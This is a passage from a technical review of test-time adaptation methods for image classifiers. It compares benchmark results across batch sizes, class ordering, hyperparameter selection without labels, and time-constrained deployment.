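Sójka and colleagues' long streams cover more kinds of data, with the four repeated benchmarks (CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126) and one run of CCC-Medium with fast transitions. Sójka and colleagues ran most methods with the settings from the original papers, which suit streams of the usual length. For batches of 10, they lowered the learning rate in proportion. The averages in the table cover all five benchmarks.

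| Method | ImageNet-C, batches of 10 | CCC, batches of 10 | Average, batches of 10 | ImageNet-C, batches of 64 | CCC, batches of 64 | Average, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Test-batch statistics | 26.9% | 22.5% | 42.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 4.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| EATA | 36.4% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
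| SAR | 30.6% | 20.3% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| RDumb | 34.3% | 28.1% | 46.2% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| PeTTA | 37.8% | 13.7% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 13.4% | 46.6% |
| CoTTA | 3.8% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| PETAL | 3.9% | 0.5% | 31.5% | 36.8% | 13.1% | 41.1% |
| RoTTA | 24.4% | 1.1% | 39.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% | 38.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 33.6% | 23.4% | 46.7% | 32.9% | 21.7% | 46.1% |
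| AdaContrast | 2.3% | 0.4% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 39.5% | 21.8% | 48.8% | 40.4% | 23.6% | 50.4% |

With batches of 64, RDumb had the best average across the five benchmarks but led on only one, CCC. CoTTA led on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher led on CIFAR-10-C and DomainNet-126. With batches of 10, CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 52.8% to 3.8%, and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher led instead. Smaller batches give noisier statistics and more than six times as many updates, and this test does not separate the two effects.

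The ranking changes if the main goal is never to do worse than the source model. With batches of 64, EATA, SAR and RDumb beat the source model on all five benchmarks, as did frozen-teacher versions of AdaContrast, CoTTA and RoTTA. With batches of 10, only RoTTA with a frozen teacher beat it on all five. RoTTA takes its normalisation statistics from a memory of 64 images, so it depends less on the size of the incoming batch. With its usual teacher, it scored 82.5% on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 10 and 82.3% with batches of 64. The four teacher–student methods in their original form fell at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 tests, and freezing the teacher cut this to 3.

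The number of classes also matters. With batches of 64, EATA beat test-batch statistics by 7.5 to 11.9 points on four of the benchmarks. But on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, EATA scored 61.6%, compared with 79.1% for test-batch statistics.

Sójka and colleagues also included MEMO, a 2022 method that adapts to altered copies of a single image and then restores the source weights, so errors cannot build up from one image to the next. MEMO averaged 40.8%, above the source model but below test-batch statistics at either batch size. The researchers estimated that one CCC run would take 972 hours on a single graphics card, or nearly half a second per image, and stopped after 623,000 images.

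Part of the gain from adaptation in these tests comes from batch normalisation. Networks without it gained less from the teacher–student methods, even when Sójka and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best learning rate for each. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, a vision transformer scored 39.8% without adaptation and between 40.6% and 42.8% with the four original methods. A ConvNeXt network scored 29.1% without adaptation, and only AdaContrast clearly improved on that, reaching 33.4%.

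### Class order, mixed corruptions and single images

In the long corruption tests, images of different classes arrive mixed together, and neighbouring images share the same corruption or, in CCC, the same pair of corruptions. Nielen and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using networks without batch normalisation, in four settings. The ordinary setting has shuffled images in batches of 64. In the imbalanced setting, one class dominates each batch. The mixed setting shuffles all 15 corruptions together, and in the last setting images arrive one at a time.

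| Network and method | Ordinary | Imbalanced labels | Mixed corruptions | Batches of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group norm, source model | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Group norm, Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| Group norm, SAR | 36.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 35.8% |
| Group norm, ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% | 37.6% | 0.1% |
| Group norm, DeYO | 44.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| Group norm, DSBR | 49.7% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 41.6% |
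| Vision transformer, source model | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Vision transformer, Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| Vision transformer, SAR | 54.2% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| Vision transformer, ROID | 64.6% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Vision transformer, DeYO | 61.8% | 62.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer, DSBR | 64.9% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% |

ROID has both the highest and the lowest score in the table, with the same network and images. Its prior correction component adjusts predictions to the class frequencies it estimates from the batch. When 64 images of the same class arrive together, that estimate nearly identifies the class, which probably explains why ROID scored 86.4% on them and 64.6% on shuffled images. If the most common prediction in the batch is wrong, the same correction would spread the mistake to the other images, which may be why the weaker group-normalised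 network scored 2.7%. Nielen and colleagues do not explain the 0.1% score with single images. It barely varied between runs, so the cause may be a calculation that fails when the batch holds one image, rather than gradual drift.

Tent did well on the vision transformer in three settings but fell below the source model on mixed corruptions. DeYO was steadier across the settings, though in three settings its scores on the group-normalised network varied by four to six points between runs.

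Nielen and colleagues' method, DSBR, came first on both networks in the ordinary and mixed settings. The table shows the version with the slower running estimate of class frequencies. With the default estimate, the vision transformer scored only 42.2% on imbalanced labels, barely above no adaptation. A stream that arrives in class order therefore favours methods that use that order.

Milder ordering affects scores much less. Lim and colleagues compared shuffled ImageNet-C streams with streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. ROID scored 48.6% on the shuffled streams and 48.3% on the ordered ones, and most methods' scores changed by less than a point. The two studies differ in more than the degree of ordering, because Lim and colleagues used a network with batch normalisation.

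Good results on ImageNet-C did not carry over to the medical images. DeYO had the second-best average gain in the four settings on both networks, but its medical results with group-normalised networks were mixed and, on average, worse than the source model's.

### Settings chosen with labels

Users must choose a method's learning rate, thresholds and other settings without labels to check the choice. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten methods and found that choosing settings is extremely difficult. Each update changes the model used on later batches, so a setting that looks best on the first few batches can do badly later. They also found that the benefit of adaptation depended heavily on the source model. They picked settings using the test labels, so their results give an upper limit on what a user could get.

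Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much of that limit survives without the labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets with batches of 10. Most methods had eight combinations of learning rate and momentum to choose from, and SAR and EATA had eight more for their own thresholds. The rules for choosing included:

- accuracy on ordinary training-type images, measured after adaptation
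- the best settings from a different benchmark
- the lowest entropy on the test images
- the best agreement between predictions for an image and an altered copy of it
- accuracy on 100 randomly chosen test images with labels

The table shows the ImageNet-C accuracy each rule led to, next to the best result available with all the labels. The source model scored 18.0%.

| Method | Ordinary images | Other benchmark | Lowest entropy | Best agreement | 100 labels | All labels |
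|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| EATA | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| SAR | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| MEMO | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

EATA is the best method in the table when settings are chosen using all the labels. With settings borrowed from CIFAR-100-C, it scores below the unadapted source model and more than 16 points below Tent. The median of EATA's configurations scored 18.7%, so about half of them did no better than the source model. EATA also had more settings to search over, which raises its best score when labels guide the choice but adds ways to choose badly without them.

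When versions of Tent and EATA were chosen by lowest entropy, the chosen versions had collapsed. Selection rules that repeat a method's own objective generally did badly. Cygert and colleagues found that agreement between predictions on altered copies of an image worked fairly well as a rule for the entropy methods, and that a measure of how tightly features cluster worked for AdaContrast and similar methods. Both rules usually came within a few points of the best result.

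That pairing failed on longer streams. On CIFAR-100-C repeated ten times, Tent with settings borrowed from ImageNet-C scored 28.7%, against 60.4% with the best settings. On ImageNet-R repeated ten times, choosing by the clustering measure gave a version of AdaContrast that scored 7.4%, though the same rule had matched the best result at the stream's usual length. Only rules that used some true labels worked consistently. Choosing settings with a hundred labelled test images usually brought accuracy within one point of the best. Checking the adapted model on labelled images from the training distribution avoided the failed versions but often lost a few points, and test-time adaptation rules out using those images.

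MEMO depended least on the rule because it restores the source weights after every image. Its best score was also well below Tent's.

Sójka and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in 2026 when they multiplied the learning rates of the teacher–student methods by 10 and by 50 on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence. CoTTA's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 4.1% at 10 times the original rate and to 0.1% at 50 times. AdaContrast's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 19.6%, then fell to 12.4%. With a frozen teacher, AdaContrast scored 32.7% at the highest rate.

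### When adaptation harms or does nothing

An average over a benchmark can also hide the conditions in which adaptation does not help. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reported results separately for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from the source model each time and using batches of 200. Test-batch statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, EATA by 12.3 and Tent by 13.3.

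| Severity | Source model | Test-batch statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the statistics. Most of it was on noise corruptions, where the three methods gained 26 to 28 points, compared with about 5 points on weather corruptions. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

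Tent scored below the source model in 6 of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did so in 7. These were mild brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur conditions, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The largest reported loss was only 1.1 points, by Tent at the lowest brightness level. Test-batch statistics lost 0.8 points there, so most of Tent's loss came from replacing good stored statistics with noisier ones. Nado and colleagues saw the same effect on ordinary photographs in 2020.

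EATA differed from test-batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average, which Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute to its filter for unreliable images. Their settings suggest a more specific explanation. They used a similarity threshold of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, which are EATA's values for ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. A confident prediction on ten balanced classes has a similarity of 0.32 to the running average, so this threshold would drop nearly every image after the first batch. If so, the result reflects the use of ImageNet settings on CIFAR-10 and is little evidence of how EATA performs with its proper settings.

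They also ran a continuous stream of 256 batches through six corruptions and saw no decline. Tent scored 76.4% when Gaussian noise returned, up from 74.4% the first time. But 256 updates is a short run, barely more than the 200 or so that filtered entropy needed to peak in Press and colleagues' tests.

On six corruptions, Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with 128, then slipped to 84.8% with 512, while test-batch statistics and EATA kept improving. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps for the same number of images, which would produce this pattern, though the study did not vary the two separately.

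### Adaptation against the clock

All of these tests wait for each method to finish before they supply the next batch. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, ranked methods under time limits, using a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C at severity 5. On their graphics card, the source model needed 38.7 milliseconds for a batch of 64. They put a price on delay in three ways:

- Hard deadlines: batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any that it has no time to process.
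- Impatience: the system answers every batch, but an answer loses value the longer the user waits. It keeps half its value when the response takes a set time T.
- A budget: the method may use a fixed amount of extra time for each corruption, and after that the model stays frozen.

The table gives the strictest version of each test. In the deadline column, a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds and lost batches count as wrong. In the impatience column, T is 50 milliseconds, and the budget is one second. CMF, the 2024 relative of ROID that lets its stored source weights drift, had the highest accuracy when time did not count.

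| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | Hard deadline | Impatience | One-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Test-batch statistics | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EATA without its penalty | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT's loss | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
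| DeYO | 129.7 ms | 48.8% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Under the hard deadline, Tent can process only 41% of the batches, because each takes 97 milliseconds and a new one arrives every 40. EATA, which uses filtered entropy, also processes 41%. It is right on 45.6% of the images it processes, so its score is 18.7%. To match the score of test-batch statistics, EATA would need to be right on 75% of those images. SAR would need 150%, so no gain in accuracy could make up for its slowness.

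The impatience score multiplies accuracy by 1/(1 + d/(T − λ)), where d is the extra waiting time and λ is the normal processing time, which Sreeram and colleagues set at 39.9 milliseconds. EATA's gradient step adds about 58 milliseconds of waiting. With T at 50 milliseconds, the factor is 1/(1 + 58/10.1), or about 0.15, which reduces an accuracy of 48.4% to a score of 7.2%.

The one-second budget caused a different failure. Most gradient methods used it up within about 20 of the 781 batches. They had been adapting normally until then, but the frozen models scored 0.1%, the same as always predicting one class. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation statistics, which came from too few batches to be usable when the models froze. The method with SHOT's loss kept the source statistics and still scored 32.2% after freezing. These failures came from stopping adaptation partway,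 so they are not evidence of prediction bias.

Looser time limits restore the usual ranking of the methods. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking under hard deadlines nearly matched the ranking without a time limit (rank correlation 0.97), whereas at the fastest rate the correlation was −0.19. Across 16 time limits and 15 corruptions, CMF came first in only 29 of 240 cases and scored below the source model in 79. EATA without its penalty came first in 103, mostly under moderate limits, although it had not come first on any corruption without a time limit.

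Sreeram and colleagues restored the source weights before each corruption, so their results don't measure long-run stability. They do show how much time some guards add. SAR takes twice as long as Tent because of its careful step, whereas the filters in EATA add less than a millisecond per batch. The best method also depends on the network and the hardware. On a vision transformer, NEO, which uses no gradients, won 81 of 225 cases, though it never came first when time was unlimited. The winners changed on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, because gradient steps run less efficiently on ordinary processors.
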